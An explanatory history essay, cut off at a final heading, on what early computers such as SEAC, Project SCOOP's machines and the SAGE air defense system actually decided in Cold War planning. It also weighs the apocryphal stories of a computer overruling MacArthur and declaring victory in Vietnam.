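# What Early Computers Actually Decided in Cold War Military and Policy Planning

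## What could computers do for military planners in the 1950s and 1960s?

The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted from about 1947 to 1991, began at almost the same time as the digital computer. The American armed forces paid for several of the first machines and used them for budgets, supply and weapons design, and later for air defense and nuclear war planning. From the 1950s on, stories spread that the computers were making strategic decisions themselves. In one of the best known, a computer overruled General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Judging such stories requires knowing what the computers could do and who turned their results into orders.

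### A computer of 1950

SEAC, the Standards Eastern Automatic Computer, is a good example because its engineers published detailed records. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory in Washington, built it with Air Force money. It began useful work in May 1950, and officials dedicated it on June 20. The bureau meant it as a stopgap because government agencies were waiting for three UNIVACs, the first American commercial computers, and deliveries were slipping. NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards*, a history from the bureau's successor agency, credits George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the Air Force, with pushing for the interim machine.

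SEAC, a stored-program computer, kept its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so it could go from one step to the next, or alter a step, without an operator's help. On ENIAC, a computer completed in 1946, operators set up each calculation by hand with switches and plugs, so the instructions could not change at the electronic speed of the arithmetic.

That memory held only 512 "words", each either a number of about 13 decimal digits or one instruction. This is 3,072 bytes in modern terms, roughly the characters on one closely typed page. The words circulated as pulses of sound through tubes of mercury, and the machine often had to wait for the right one to come round. With that wait included, an addition took a little under a thousandth of a second on average and a multiplication about three thousandths, according to the engineers' account published by the National Bureau of Standards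 (1955). That is more than 300 multiplications a second, far more than any room of clerks could do with desk calculators.

Entering the program and data was much slower. A typist punched them into paper tape, which SEAC at first read through Teletype equipment at two seconds a word, so filling the memory took about 17 minutes. The engineers later added magnetic wire, in cartridges adapted from an office dictating machine, which cut the loading time to about 12 seconds. They also added magnetic tapes for problems too big for the memory, and equipment that transferred data to and from punched cards.

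SEAC also broke down often. From October 1950 to March 1953 it was in working order for 72 percent of the hours scheduled for computing. In one month that the engineers analyzed closely, it lost 112 of 477 hours. Three faulty transformers caused more than 17 of those lost hours, and the staff never diagnosed 20 of the failures. Technicians pulled about 120 vacuum tubes and 1,000 diodes for testing every week. Some of the lost time came from the engineers' own experiments, since they were rebuilding the machine while others used it. The record was good by the standards of 1950, and NIST calls it a surprise and an encouragement to the field.

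Faults that did not stop the machine were more worrying for anyone relying on the results. Input and output equipment failed more often than anything else, and SEAC had no automatic check on what it read in. Wrong data often got past even the checks programmers had written into their calculations. To catch these errors, operators had the machine add up everything it had just read and compared the sum with a known total.

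### Project SCOOP

The Air Force wanted SEAC for Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs), a group it had set up in June 1947 to speed up its planning. A "program" here was a schedule of how many aircraft, crews, mechanics, spare parts and tons of fuel the service would need each month to get from its present state to an intended one. Staff officers worked out these schedules with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and a full one could take years. Dantzig was the project's chief mathematician.

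His contribution was linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. The planner lists the possible activities, writes each limit as a linear equation (one that only multiplies quantities by constants and adds the results), and picks one total, such as cost, to minimize or maximize. In symbols, the planner chooses quantities *X*, none of them negative, so that *AX* = *b* and *cX* is as small as possible. Here *A* records what each activity uses or produces, *b* the amounts available or required, and *c* the cost of one unit of each activity.

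In *Linear Programming*, a memoir of how the field began, Dantzig used a small example to explain why nobody had planned this way before. An officer must assign 70 men to 70 jobs, and the value of each pairing is known. The number of possible assignments is 70 × 69 × 68 and so on down to 1, which is more than 1 followed by 100 zeros and too many for any computer ever to compare. Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 avoids comparing them all by moving from one workable plan to a better neighboring one until no neighboring plan is better.

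According to Dantzig, planners before linear programming could not search for a best plan, so those in authority issued "ground rules" and the staff built a plan that the rules allowed. Linear programming replaced these rules with a single explicit objective. The commander's judgment then went into choosing that objective and into the figures for what each activity was worth.

Saul Gass, a mathematician who joined Project SCOOP in 1952, described one of its problems to Visco and Sheldon (2005), in *Saul I. Gass Interview (MORS)*. The Air Force needed a different number of newly trained mechanics each month. It could run the training schools at a steady rate and accept a surplus of mechanics, or keep the surplus small by varying the training rate. Gass adapted the simplex method to find the best plan for every possible weighting of these two aims. The method could not determine which weighting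 was right, so someone in the Air Force still had to decide how much a surplus mattered compared with a steady training rate.

SCOOP's computers could solve only small planning problems. In 1951 SEAC took 18 hours to solve a deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables, Gass recalled in *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), a report from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. A full table of that size has 3,408 entries, more than six times what SEAC's original memory could hold, so much of the time probably went on moving numbers to and from tape. The UNIVAC that the Air Force accepted in the Pentagon basement in June 1952 could take problems of up to 250 equations and 500 variables. Dantzig's problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, with 140 restrictions and 4,900 variables, would still have had too many variables.

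A comprehensive Air Force plan was much larger, with about 25,000 activities over 36 time stages, or some 900,000 variables. For plans of this size, SCOOP resorted to what its staff called triangular models. The analyst enters a starting quantity, such as the number of bomber wings that must be ready in a given month. The model then computes the number of crews, instructors, training fields and so on, calculating each line from the lines above it. There are no alternatives to compare. *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, Klein's history of military-funded mathematics, describes the results as achievable with the computers of the day but short of optimal.

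The calculations that covered the whole Air Force were very long chains of arithmetic starting from goals that people had already set, while the method that could pick a best plan ran only on small problems. Machine calculation still saved time. Lieutenant General Edwin Rawlings, the Air Force comptroller, said at the dedication that punched-card equipment had already cut some planning jobs from years to a few months, and that the Air Force hoped SEAC would cut them to days. Klein dates the end of SCOOP to 1953, though Gass remembered it only starting to wind down in 1955. Less ambitious work continued without it. *Inventory Control Exploiting the Electronic Data Processor in the Air Force* (Gainen, 1957) described computers helping supply officers through bottlenecks of paperwork.

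### The "electronic brain"

The press, however, described computers as thinking machines. When the Army unveiled ENIAC in February 1946, the Boston Herald called it a "Mechanical Einstein", one of several headlines collected in *The Electronic Brain on Connecticut Avenue*, a local-history article from Ghosts of DC. Time magazine asked on its January 1950 cover whether man could build a superman. That June, Austin Stevens's New York Times report on the SEAC dedication carried a subheadline saying that the machine "Can Remember and Decide". The Evening Star predicted the end of "Brain Labor" in its headline. "Electronic brain" became the popular name for any digital computer, and CBS used one on television to forecast the 1952 presidential election.

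"Remember and decide" did correspond to features in the engineers' description. The machine remembered by storing 512 words in mercury tubes. Deciding was most likely an instruction called comparison, one of the eleven operations SEAC could perform when it opened. The machine checked whether one number was smaller than another. If it was, the machine took its next instruction from one place in memory, and if not, from another. A programmer could use this, for instance, to make the program work out an order when the stock of a part fell below the month's requirement. All later software depends on this kind of instruction, but the programmer chooses both branches, and the condition for taking each, before the machine starts.

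Stevens also reported that SEAC could multiply two eleven-digit numbers in 250 millionths of a second. The multiplication time in the engineers' own table is about twelve times as long.

The reporters were more skeptical than their headlines suggested. A Science Service story of October 1946 pointed out that the "super-brains" could not actually think, and the Evening Star excluded "Original Thought" from the mental jobs that SEAC could take over. Barton (1950), in *New Robot Brain Unveiled at UCLA*, reported for the Los Angeles Times on SWAC, SEAC's western sister machine. He described such robots as slaves that carried out instructions to the letter, but also wrote that SWAC did think to an extent.

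The historian Slava Gerovitch, in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), recounts how the Soviet press ridiculed American talk of thinking machines and fantasies of robots giving military orders while the Soviet military was secretly building its own computers. The military used its Strela computers for calculations in hydrogen bomb design and simulations of nuclear strikes.

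### RAND and the chain of command

Much of the American thinking about how to use such calculations came from RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica, California, that began with Air Force money and studied nuclear strategy and the choice of weapons. Dantzig moved there from the Pentagon in 1952. In those years RAND worked for the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons production. Its computing department, described in *RAND and the Information Evolution*, a memoir by one of its engineers (Ware, 2008), did computing for RAND's analysts and worked with its mathematicians on war games, simulations and battle models. Memory was still scarce there in 1965, when two RAND programmers described how to make room for large calculations by doing without the manufacturer's operating system, the software that manages the machine.

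RAND analysts and SCOOP mathematicians could advise the military but not give orders. An analyst wrote a study or ran a model and briefed an officer, who could use the work, send it back, set it aside, or, if it had merit, take it to the generals who ran the service. The Secretary of Defense, a civilian, settled disputes among the services over forces and money. The Secretary answered to the president, the commander in chief, and Congress voted the funds. Senior officials were sometimes familiar with this kind of work. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, had been a wartime colleague of Dantzig's in the Army Air Forces' statistical office. Dantzig listed three steps to a successful application when writing about the economist Wassily Leontief, whose model of the American economy had inspired linear programming, and the last step was convincing policy makers to use the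 output.

### What counts as deciding

A computer in this chain can play four roles. It can calculate a quantity. Barton wrote that hundreds of women had needed a year and a half to compile rocket-firing tables during the Second World War, and that SWAC could have done it in a month. It can display a situation, as the screens of SAGE, the air defense system that began operating in 1958, showed operators the aircraft in their sector. It can recommend an action: the 1951 run on SEAC produced the deployment that scored best on the stated objective, and the Air Force could take it or leave it. And it can set off an action itself. Barton's illustration was an antiaircraft gun. A computer takes the airplane's present and past positions, predicts where it will be, and a shell goes up to meet it there. (SWAC was not connected to any gun.)

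The word "decide" needs a stricter meaning here than headline writers gave it. A machine decides when its output takes effect without a person who has both the authority and a real chance to refuse it. By this definition, a machine may be deciding even when a person is present. For example, a technician at a console may see that a result is absurd but have no authority to stop it, or a general may have the authority but only ninety seconds to use it and no information except the computer's own report.

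Knowing which of the four roles a computer played is not enough to establish what it decided. A machine that sets off an action has usually decided something, though perhaps something small. In Barton's example, the computer determined where the shell was aimed, but the gun crew could still choose whether to engage the airplane. A recommendation normally leaves the decision to whoever receives it, but it is effectively an order if that person has no time to consider it or no power to reject it.

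In the newspapers' sense of the word, SEAC decided something every time it reached a comparison instruction. In the stricter sense it decided nothing for the Air Force, because its results were figures on paper that Gass or someone like him had to carry back to the Pentagon. The 900,000-variable plans are harder to classify because no officer could rework one by hand. In one way, faster computation made it easier to reject a plan. INFORMS notes that before SCOOP, late changes that needed extensive recalculation were impossible. A general who disliked a plan therefore had little hope of seeing another in time. But even a general who could reject a whole plan could hardly have spotted one wrong figure in it, and SEAC's log shows how easily a wrong figure could get in.

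## Did a computer overrule MacArthur in Korea or declare victory in Vietnam?

In the fullest version of the story about General MacArthur, officials agreed in advance to accept a computer's answer, so nobody could refuse it and the machine decided in the strict sense. In a second famous story, a Pentagon computer reported that the United States had already won the Vietnam War. Both stories can be tested by finding an early version, seeing which details change from teller to teller, and checking the rest against the documents.

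### Anders and the "Electric Brain"

The best-known early version of the MacArthur story comes from the German philosopher Günther Anders. His book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956, "The Obsolescence of the Human") discusses what he called Promethean shame, the shame people feel beside the perfection of the things they have made. Most of his examples are anonymous, but he presented the MacArthur story as an identifiable historical event, and his heading calls the general a precedent.

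In Anders's account, MacArthur proposed measures at the start of the Korean conflict that could have set off a third world war. Others took the decision away from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain" (Anders uses the English words) as the court of last resort, rather than deciding themselves or passing it to people better qualified. They fed the machine data on the American and enemy economies, but only data that could be put into numbers. Deaths and ruined countries therefore counted only as profit or loss, and nobody asked whether the war would be just. After a few seconds it produced the answer "Verlustgeschäft", a losing deal, meaning that the war would be a catastrophe for the American economy.

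MacArthur, humiliated, left the army and became president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that he took the job for revenge, because he could order the machines about only there.

Anders names no source for the story, which he calls "ein global offenes Geheimnis", a worldwide open secret. The passage has three endnotes. In the first he mocks the engineers for thinking of feeding when they hear the word "brain", in the second he discusses being ashamed of shame, and in the third he sketches a novel in which MacArthur finds that he needs the machines' verdicts to run a company too. Anders does not identify the officials who took the decision away, the machine, or its location, and he does not mention President Harry Truman.

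Anders's one warning in the text concerns MacArthur's motive for taking the job, where he leaves open whether he has strayed from fact into "Philosophy Fiction". The warning doesn't cover the computer's verdict, which he presents as something everybody knew.

If the MacArthur story was an open secret, others should have told it before 1956. One possible source is the journalist Robert Jungk, whose book on America, *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen*, was out by 1953, when a Dutch translation appeared as *De toekomst is reeds begonnen*. Jungk's book has a chapter called "Das Elektronenorakel" (the electronic oracle), and Anders calls his computer an "Orakelmaschine" (oracle machine). That makes Jungk worth checking, but a chapter title does not show that he told the MacArthur story, and "oracle" was an obvious metaphor for a machine whose answers few people could check. Anders could as easily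 have picked the story up from a newspaper or in conversation.

Later writers have mostly taken the story from Anders without asking where he got it. In *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*, an article on Anders's critique of cybernetics, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018) note that his remarks about feeding the "Electric Brain" refer to the military machinery of the Korean War. They do not pursue the point, because they are interested in what the passage suggests about social networks.

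The Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, an essay in a symposium on Anders, goes further. It credits him with the view that the outsourcing of war decisions began when MacArthur's strategic choices went to an "electronic brain", and it expresses no doubt. The essay also leaves out the machine's answer and goes straight to the resulting damage and death. In Anders's version, the computer stopped the larger war, and he says explicitly that its answer was more humane than the general's proposal. But he was appalled that people had asked a machine at all. A reader who knew the story only from the essay would probably conclude that the computer had made the killing worse.

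More readers will probably encounter it soon, since Against the Current (2026) reports that Christopher John Müller's English translation of the book was recently published.

### How MacArthur lost his command

The documents show that Truman made the decision and why. *The Truman-MacArthur Controversy* (Potter, 1972), an Army officer's thesis at the Command and General Staff College, drew on documents in the Truman Library and on the Army's history of the war, then still in draft. Potter also put questions to General J. Lawton Collins, who was Army Chief of Staff at the time of the decision.

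North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and MacArthur took command of the United Nations forces. The dangerous proposals came later in the war than Anders says. China intervened in late October, and by the end of the year its army had driven MacArthur's troops back from the Yalu River on the Chinese border. MacArthur then pressed for a wider war. Potter discusses the administration's analysis of three of MacArthur's suggestions, which it rejected: a naval blockade of China, the use of Chinese Nationalist troops from Formosa (Taiwan), and the bombardment of China from the air and sea.

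MacArthur kept arguing, and did so in public. According to Potter, he regarded the policy of limited war as appeasement, and his statements embarrassed the president and confused America's allies about its policy. Halvorsen, the historian of the Seventh Air Force, picks out two episodes in *Korean War*. On March 24, 1951, without consulting Washington, MacArthur sent China an ultimatum implying that the United States and its allies might attack the Chinese homeland. On April 5, Representative Joe Martin read the House a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was "no substitute for victory".

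Halvorsen places Truman's decision between those two dates. Truman wanted Secretary of the Army Frank Pace, who was in the Far East, to tell MacArthur in person. But nobody could reach Pace, and a Chicago newspaper was about to print the story, so the notice went out by wire. In the April 11 message, Truman wrote that it was "my duty as President and Commander in Chief" to replace MacArthur, and told him to turn over his commands at once to Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway.

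The dispute that followed MacArthur's dismissal helps test the story that a computer overruled him. Congress, the press and the public criticized how Truman had dismissed him, and the quarrel lasted into the 1952 elections. The Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees held long joint hearings on the dismissal and on Far East policy. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the senators that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in the wrong war, with the wrong enemy. This was a soldier's judgment about the Soviet Union, and he defended it in person under questioning.

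MacArthur's supporters in the Senate wanted to show that Truman had wronged a national hero. Evidence that Truman had let a calculating machine overrule MacArthur would have helped them greatly, because all Americans would have understood it, while most could not have followed an argument about the defense of Europe.

Truman also meets the test for deciding that Anders's officials fail. He had the authority, as even his critics generally conceded. He also had time, with about two and a half weeks between the ultimatum and the message, and only a newspaper hurried him at the end.

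### Could a machine have done it?

The Korean War began five days after officials dedicated SEAC in Washington, so at least one new computer was available, and there were others. In February 1950 the Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) had listed eight by name, from ENIAC to one called Rudy the Rooter. It told readers that such machines could solve almost any practical mathematical problem in far less time than Albert Einstein would need to state it. A reader who accepted that claim might well believe that a computer had judged a war plan.

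The computers of the time were poorly suited to such decisions. SEAC, which had a single page of memory, took 18 hours on one small deployment problem. Data on the whole American economy, let alone an enemy's, would have been too much for it, and many of the figures for China would have been guesses. Economists did have models of the American economy that a computer could run in simplified form, and such a model might estimate how much steel a larger war would use.

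The computer could not have returned "a losing deal" unless someone had first assigned a value to everything that mattered. Suppose the program added up the war's expected gains, subtracted its expected losses, and printed "loss" if the result was below zero. Someone would have had to enter one figure for the gain from defeating China and another for each soldier killed, and those two figures would have determined the answer. Anders partly recognizes this when he writes that the point of view from which the machine treats its material is fixed in advance. Even in his version, the machine only did the arithmetic, after people had chosen profit as the measure and promised to obey the result.

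Some of the story is true. MacArthur proposed steps that might have led to a much larger war, and officials in Washington refused them. In 1952 he became chairman of the board of Remington Rand, an office-machine maker, which is close to the presidency that Anders gives him. The company sold typewriters and punched-card equipment, and it had bought the firm that designed the UNIVAC.

The armed forces were also using "brains" for planning, and magazines reported it. Science News' *Electronic "Brain" Joins U. S. Army in February* (1952) appeared that January, about nine months after MacArthur's relief, though the Army had owned ENIAC since 1946. The same magazine published *Electronic "Brain" Plans Supply Problems Faster* (1953) in May of the following year. Someone who had seen headlines like these, knew that Washington had turned MacArthur down, and then read that he was running a computer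 company had every part of the story except the computer's verdict. This is a guess at how the story arose, but it doesn't depend on anything secret.

### "You won in 1964"

The Vietnam story is a joke, as the people who tell it acknowledge. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* compares two versions. One comes from Harry Summers, an Army colonel who published a critical study of American strategy in the early 1980s. The other comes from James Willbanks, a military historian and former adviser in Vietnam, who told it in Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's documentary about the war.

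| | Summers | Willbanks |
|---|---|---|
| When | 1969, as the Nixon administration takes over | 1967, under President Johnson |
| Data | Both countries' population, gross national product, manufacturing, tanks, ships, aircraft and armed forces | Ships, tanks, helicopters, artillery, machine guns, ammunition, and anything else with a number |
| Time taken | A moment | A whole weekend |
| Answer | "You won in 1964!" | "You won in 1965." |

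The question ("When will we win?") and the kind of answer are the same in both versions, but nearly everything else differs. In Summers's version, the joke is on new officials who think they can do better than their predecessors. In Willbanks's, it is on the Pentagon of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who had brought in quantitative methods from business. Willbanks's version is also more vivid, with punched cards going into a hopper on Friday and a single card waiting in the output tray on Monday. Jokes change like this as people retell them, but accounts of a real event usually vary less in the date and the names of those present.

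Summers published the story before Willbanks did, but he did not claim to have invented it. He called it a "bitter little story" that circulated in the closing days of the war, which would be some years after the scene it describes. Willbanks introduced his version as an "old apocryphal story", and neither man named a programmer or a machine.

The dates in the answers are part of the joke. A computer comparing the two countries' output, population and tanks would find the United States far ahead at any time in the 1960s, so those figures would imply an American victory even before the first American combat units landed in South Vietnam in March 1965. Summers concluded that there was more to war than what could be measured and put through a computer. Richard Goodwin, who had written speeches for Kennedy and Johnson, made the same complaint without the joke. He wrote that the important things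 were Hanoi's intentions, the Viet Cong's determination, the politics of the South and the loyalty of the peasants, and that officials made no serious effort to learn about them because they could not be charted.

Taken literally, the story has the same flaw as Anders's. No computer of the 1960s could answer "When will we win?" from a heap of statistics alone. Somebody would have had to write a program that defined winning as a number reaching a certain level and specified how to calculate that number from the data. The joke depends on leaving this person out, and it is about people who forgot that they had written the definition.

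### The victory index

Officials did try to write such a definition. On October 27, 1967, The Wall Street Journal ran an unsigned front-page item, which Nextgov reprints, about a "victory index". American strategists wanted a single statistic for progress in Vietnam that would reflect enemy infiltration and recruiting, casualties, hamlets pacified and roads cleared. Top intelligence officials had met in secret but could not work one out, and were told to keep trying.

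They were stuck because they could not work out the right weights from field reports. An index of this kind multiplies each quantity by a weight for how much it matters, then adds the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government gains 100 hamlets in one month while 2,000 enemy soldiers slip in from the North, and the next month it gains 150 hamlets while 4,000 soldiers slip in. If a hamlet is worth 20 infiltrators, the index falls from 0 to minus 1,000, and the war appears to be going worse. If a hamlet is worth 50, the index rises from 3,000 to 3,500, and the war appears to be going better. Saul Gass had met the same difficulty at Project SCOOP, though he was dealing only with surplus mechanics.

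A computer could have calculated the index in an instant once the weights existed, and it would have printed whichever trend the weights implied. The officials' trouble came before that, and no machine could help with it. (The item does not mention a computer.)

Nextgov suggests that the index may be the kernel of truth in the joke. While officials were trying out different models, some run might have shown that the index had already peaked and the war was therefore won. A program could give that result if an analyst set the level that counts as victory too low, because the index would then have crossed it in a past year. But this is speculation about a statistic that nobody had managed to construct as of October 1967. The item does show that senior people wanted what the joke mocks, a single number that would show whether they were winning. It also appeared in the year in which Willbanks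 sets his story, but he told the story about half a century later, and the coincidence is weak evidence.

Neither version of the joke contains a decision, either. The computer declares the war won, and everyone goes on fighting it.

### What a missing document proves

None of the documents described above shows a computer ruling on MacArthur's proposals or giving a date for victory in Vietnam. The more likely a document would be to turn up if a story were true, the more its absence counts against that story.

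When a search finds nothing, the odds that the event happened are roughly the odds before the search multiplied by the chance that the search would have come up empty even if the event had happened. If the odds start even and the search would miss a real document half the time, finding nothing lowers them only to one in favor against two. If it would miss one time in fifty, they fall to one against fifty. These figures are illustrative, but the two stories sit near opposite ends of that range.

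The wartime dismissal of a five-star general leaves many drafts, minutes and messages, and later memoirs by people who dislike one another. Potter searched the Truman Library for the causes of the relief, and senators had questioned the participants while the affair was still fresh. If a computer had made the decision, or if officials had agreed to abide by its answer, that would have been the cause Potter was looking for. Anders's claim that it was an open secret weakens his story, because a hostile senator would have known something that was known all over the world. Besides the lack of any record of a computer's role, the evidence against his story includes a signed order, the sequence of provocations that led up to it, and the reasons given in public by those who advised against the wider war.

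Someone on a staff may still have used a computer or punched-card machines to estimate, for example, the shipping needed for a blockade of China, and the figures may have ended up in a memorandum. The records that rule out a machine's verdict do little to rule out this kind of calculation, because a historian of the quarrel between Truman and MacArthur would have no reason to note which equipment had produced a table.

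The lack of records means much less for the Vietnam story. If some programmers did run the question one weekend, as a prank or in earnest, they would have left one punched card and perhaps a line in a machine-room log. Offices throw such things away, and any that survived would be hard to find among the war's paperwork, since a single computerized reporting system produced some 90,000 pages a month. Nobody can prove that it never happened, but the only reason to think it did is a story that its own tellers call apocryphal.

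An older copy of either story would be little evidence that the events happened. A 1951 newspaper column about MacArthur and an electronic brain would show that Anders had not invented the story, and it might show where the mistake began. A 1968 copy of the Vietnam story would rule out Summers's setting, since the Nixon administration had not yet taken office, but the event itself would remain as doubtful as before. Better evidence would be a record made by someone who was there, such as a program that defined victory, a log of the run, or, for Korea, a document in which officials agreed to accept whatever answer the computer gave.

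## What did the SAGE air defense computers decide?

The Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to find Soviet bombers and shoot them down. Its computers filled the second floors of concrete blockhouses on air bases in the United States and Canada, and telephone lines connected them to radars, fighter bases and missile sites. Of the computers of the period, they were the most likely to have made military decisions, because their output could direct weapons.

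SAGE grew out of the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. George Valley, a physicist at MIT, led an Air Force committee that proposed sending radar reports over telephone lines to a central computer. MIT had a machine that might do the job, Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester's group had begun as the controller for a flight simulator. Unlike the calculating machines of the day, it had to keep pace with events as they happened. MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory designed SAGE, IBM manufactured its computer, the AN/FSQ-7, and RAND supplied programmers. The first sector, around New York, became operational on June 26, 1958, according to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, an Air Force history that was originally secret.

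Each blockhouse, or direction center, ran the air defense of one sector. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by the engineers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, described a computing system with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes that carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. Each center had two identical computers. One ran the defense and sent changes in the air picture to the other several times a minute, so that the standby could take over within seconds. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public talk by two SAGE veterans and a historian, put the total downtime at one to ten hours a year. By comparison, the earlier SEAC computer had been out of order for more than a quarter of its scheduled hours.

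### One unknown aircraft

A long-range radar, a radar ship or a patrol plane first detected an aircraft approaching the coast. Equipment at the large radar sites turned the radar echo into digital code and sent it down a telephone line. The computer converted reports from many radars to a single set of map coordinates and joined successive reports into a track with a position and a velocity. James Wong, one of the programmers, recalled that the master program was timed to a 15-second radar sweep. An aircraft that moved two nautical miles between sweeps was flying at eight nautical miles a minute.

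This was calculation, one of the four roles a computer can play. Tracking operators watched the results. One reason, according to Everett and colleagues, was that people recognized some patterns faster than any computer of the time and could act on them. An operator could therefore object to a track that looked wrong, though nobody could rework the arithmetic behind all the tracks.

The next step was to identify the aircraft. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a manual for the computer, lists three methods. Some aircraft carried a radio device, the Mark X, that answered a coded signal. Aircraft entering over the coast had to use set corridors and identify themselves with prearranged check words and maneuvers. Military and commercial flights had to file flight plans, which the computer continuously and automatically compared with the radar tracks. It notified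 the staff each time an aircraft strayed from its course.

The computer came closest to deciding something in normal operation when it identified aircraft. An aircraft with a working Mark X needed no further identification in SAGE. A match between a track and a flight plan presumably also settled the identification unless someone checked it. Identification operators had the authority to question a match, and SAGE consoles could display different categories of track. But with airliners overhead all day, operators had little reason to look at tracks the computer had already identified. If a bomber had arrived near the place and time an airliner was due, the program might have matched it to the airliner's flight plan, and no alarm would have sounded.

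People had settled much of this before the computer was switched on, since they had to specify how far off course an aircraft could be before it counted as a deviation. Wong remembered the early specifications as so vague and incomplete that three programmers would interpret them three ways. The programmers spent much of their time in one room trying to agree on an interpretation.

The unknown aircraft matches nothing, so a person has to judge it. Everett and colleagues named identification as one of the "tactical judgments" that required operators. At this point the computer's role was to show the coastline and the tracks on an operator's 19-inch screen. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how the operator could point a hand-held light gun at an aircraft on the screen to assign it an identification number. The operator could also ask for more information or, in this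 case, decline to call the track hostile.

The operators saw only a selection of the data, however, because the computer filtered it for each console. It could also force an urgent display onto the screen. Some consoles had a small second tube that could show why the computer had rejected an operator's action. Everett and colleagues give no example, but the rejected actions were probably entries that the program could not process, such as a command with a missing number. Even so, operators had to act in a form that the programmers had foreseen.

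An Air Force film that Earnest and colleagues showed at their talk shows the rest of the sequence. An alarm sounds in the weapons section once the identification operators have called the track hostile. The Senior Director and Senior Weapons Director assess the threat and assign the track to a Weapons Director, who decides to send interceptors and hands control to an Intercept Director. The computer supplied the information, including predicted interception points, which came close to recommendations because they showed which fighters could reach the bomber. Any of these officers could decide not to proceed. A combat center above them, with a similar computer, supervised several sectors, allocated weapons among them and ordered conditions of alert.

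Once the fighters were in the air, the computer calculated the heading, speed and altitude that would bring each one to the bomber. At first a controller read these instructions to the pilot by radio. Later a data link sent them directly from the computer to a cockpit display, with the Intercept Director supervising and the pilot able to ignore them. The SAGE computer had no part in the firing. In the film, the fighters lock on to the bombers themselves and launch rockets, and the computer then guides them home.

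### The arithmetic of an interception

The calculation behind the guidance is simple for one fighter and one bomber. Suppose, in round figures, that the bomber covers 8 nautical miles a minute, the fighter covers 15, and they start 230 miles apart, heading straight at each other. The gap closes by 8 + 15 = 23 miles every minute, so they meet after 230 / 23 = 10 minutes. By then the fighter has flown 150 miles from its base and the bomber has flown 80.

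Now suppose the bomber is 230 miles due north of the base but flying due east. A fighter that heads for the bomber's present position will always be behind it, so the computer has to find the point that both can reach at the same moment. After *t* minutes the bomber has flown 8*t* miles east, and the fighter has flown 15*t* miles in a straight line. By Pythagoras, 230² + (8*t*)² = (15*t*)², so *t* is about 18 minutes. The fighter must aim about 32 degrees east of north and fly 272 miles, which may be more than its fuel allows. If the bomber turns, the computer must solve the problem again from the new track.

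Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on the guidance equations at Lincoln Laboratory, recalled that the first version of the real program did not account for a fighter's turning radius. A pilot who had to approach a bomber from the side would not have reached the right position. A later version included the turning radius. An error like this could have spoiled an interception, but the programmers could find and correct it, and the guidance problem had a right answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the war.

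The same arithmetic shows how much time people had to refuse. If the identification and weapons officers in the head-on case argue for five minutes before the fighter takes off, the bomber covers 40 miles, leaving 190. The two aircraft then meet about eight and a quarter minutes after takeoff, 124 miles from the base instead of 150. Each minute of argument moves the interception roughly five miles closer to the base, a loss the defenders could accept.

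If radar first picks up the bomber only 46 miles out, an interceptor that takes off immediately meets it two minutes later, 30 miles from the base. After a five-minute argument, the bomber is six miles from the base. The officer still has the authority to refuse, but hardly any chance to use it well. Low-flying aircraft could fly under the long-range radars, so SAGE relied on many smaller "gap-filler" radars to catch them. The officers' room for judgment depended on the radars at least as much as on the computer.

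### BOMARC

SAGE also controlled BOMARC, an antiaircraft missile that Boeing built for the Air Force and that could carry a nuclear warhead. It took off vertically on a rocket, switched to a ramjet engine, and flew at high altitude with its radar pointing down. SAGE guided it toward the bomber and signaled it to start searching, and the missile was then supposed to find its target and dive. Unlike a fighter, BOMARC had no pilot who could notice that the "bomber" was an airliner, so the last person with a clear chance to refuse was the Intercept Director who launched it.

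At the 1998 talk, an audience member asked whether the system could launch without human intervention, and Earnest said it could not. A Weapons Director had to designate the target and hand it to an Intercept Director, who then launched the missile or the interceptor. Paul Edwards, the historian on the panel, added that the designers had considered automatic launch. The rule that two people must act was therefore a choice, and the equipment alone did not guarantee it.

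Earnest's group found two faults that bypassed the rule. A crew could check the electronics on the ground by switching the missile site to "test" and sending it simulated firing commands. One engineer noticed that if somebody then switched it back to "operate" without resetting each missile individually, every missile that had received a test command would rise to its launch position and fire. Boeing quickly devised a fix.

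The other fault turned up about a year later, while Earnest was leading the team that certified BOMARC for nuclear warheads. The team had to show that an accidental launch was extremely improbable and that a deliberate one would take at least two "berserk" people. Launch commands travelled from the computer to the missile site over two telephone lines, and a small box at the site switched to the backup if the main line failed. If the backup had failed as well, the box amplified the noise on the line and turned it into random ones and zeros. The missile's electronics could mistake some of these for a message. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that a firing command would appear by chance in a little over two minutes.

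After a firing command, the missile also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, and a long message is far less likely to occur by chance than a short one. For example (the lengths are invented), a particular string of 10 random bits comes up about once in a thousand tries, and one of 40 bits about once in a trillion. The team concluded that a missile receiving a firing command by chance would rise to its launch position and then abort. Earnest said that a missile did this in suburban Washington two weeks after he published the analysis. Engineers changed the box so that it shut down when the second line failed.

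Neither an officer nor the SAGE computer ordered that missile up. Requiring two people protects against a reckless officer but not against noise on a telephone line. The length of the message that the missile needed prevented a launch.

### The Army's objection

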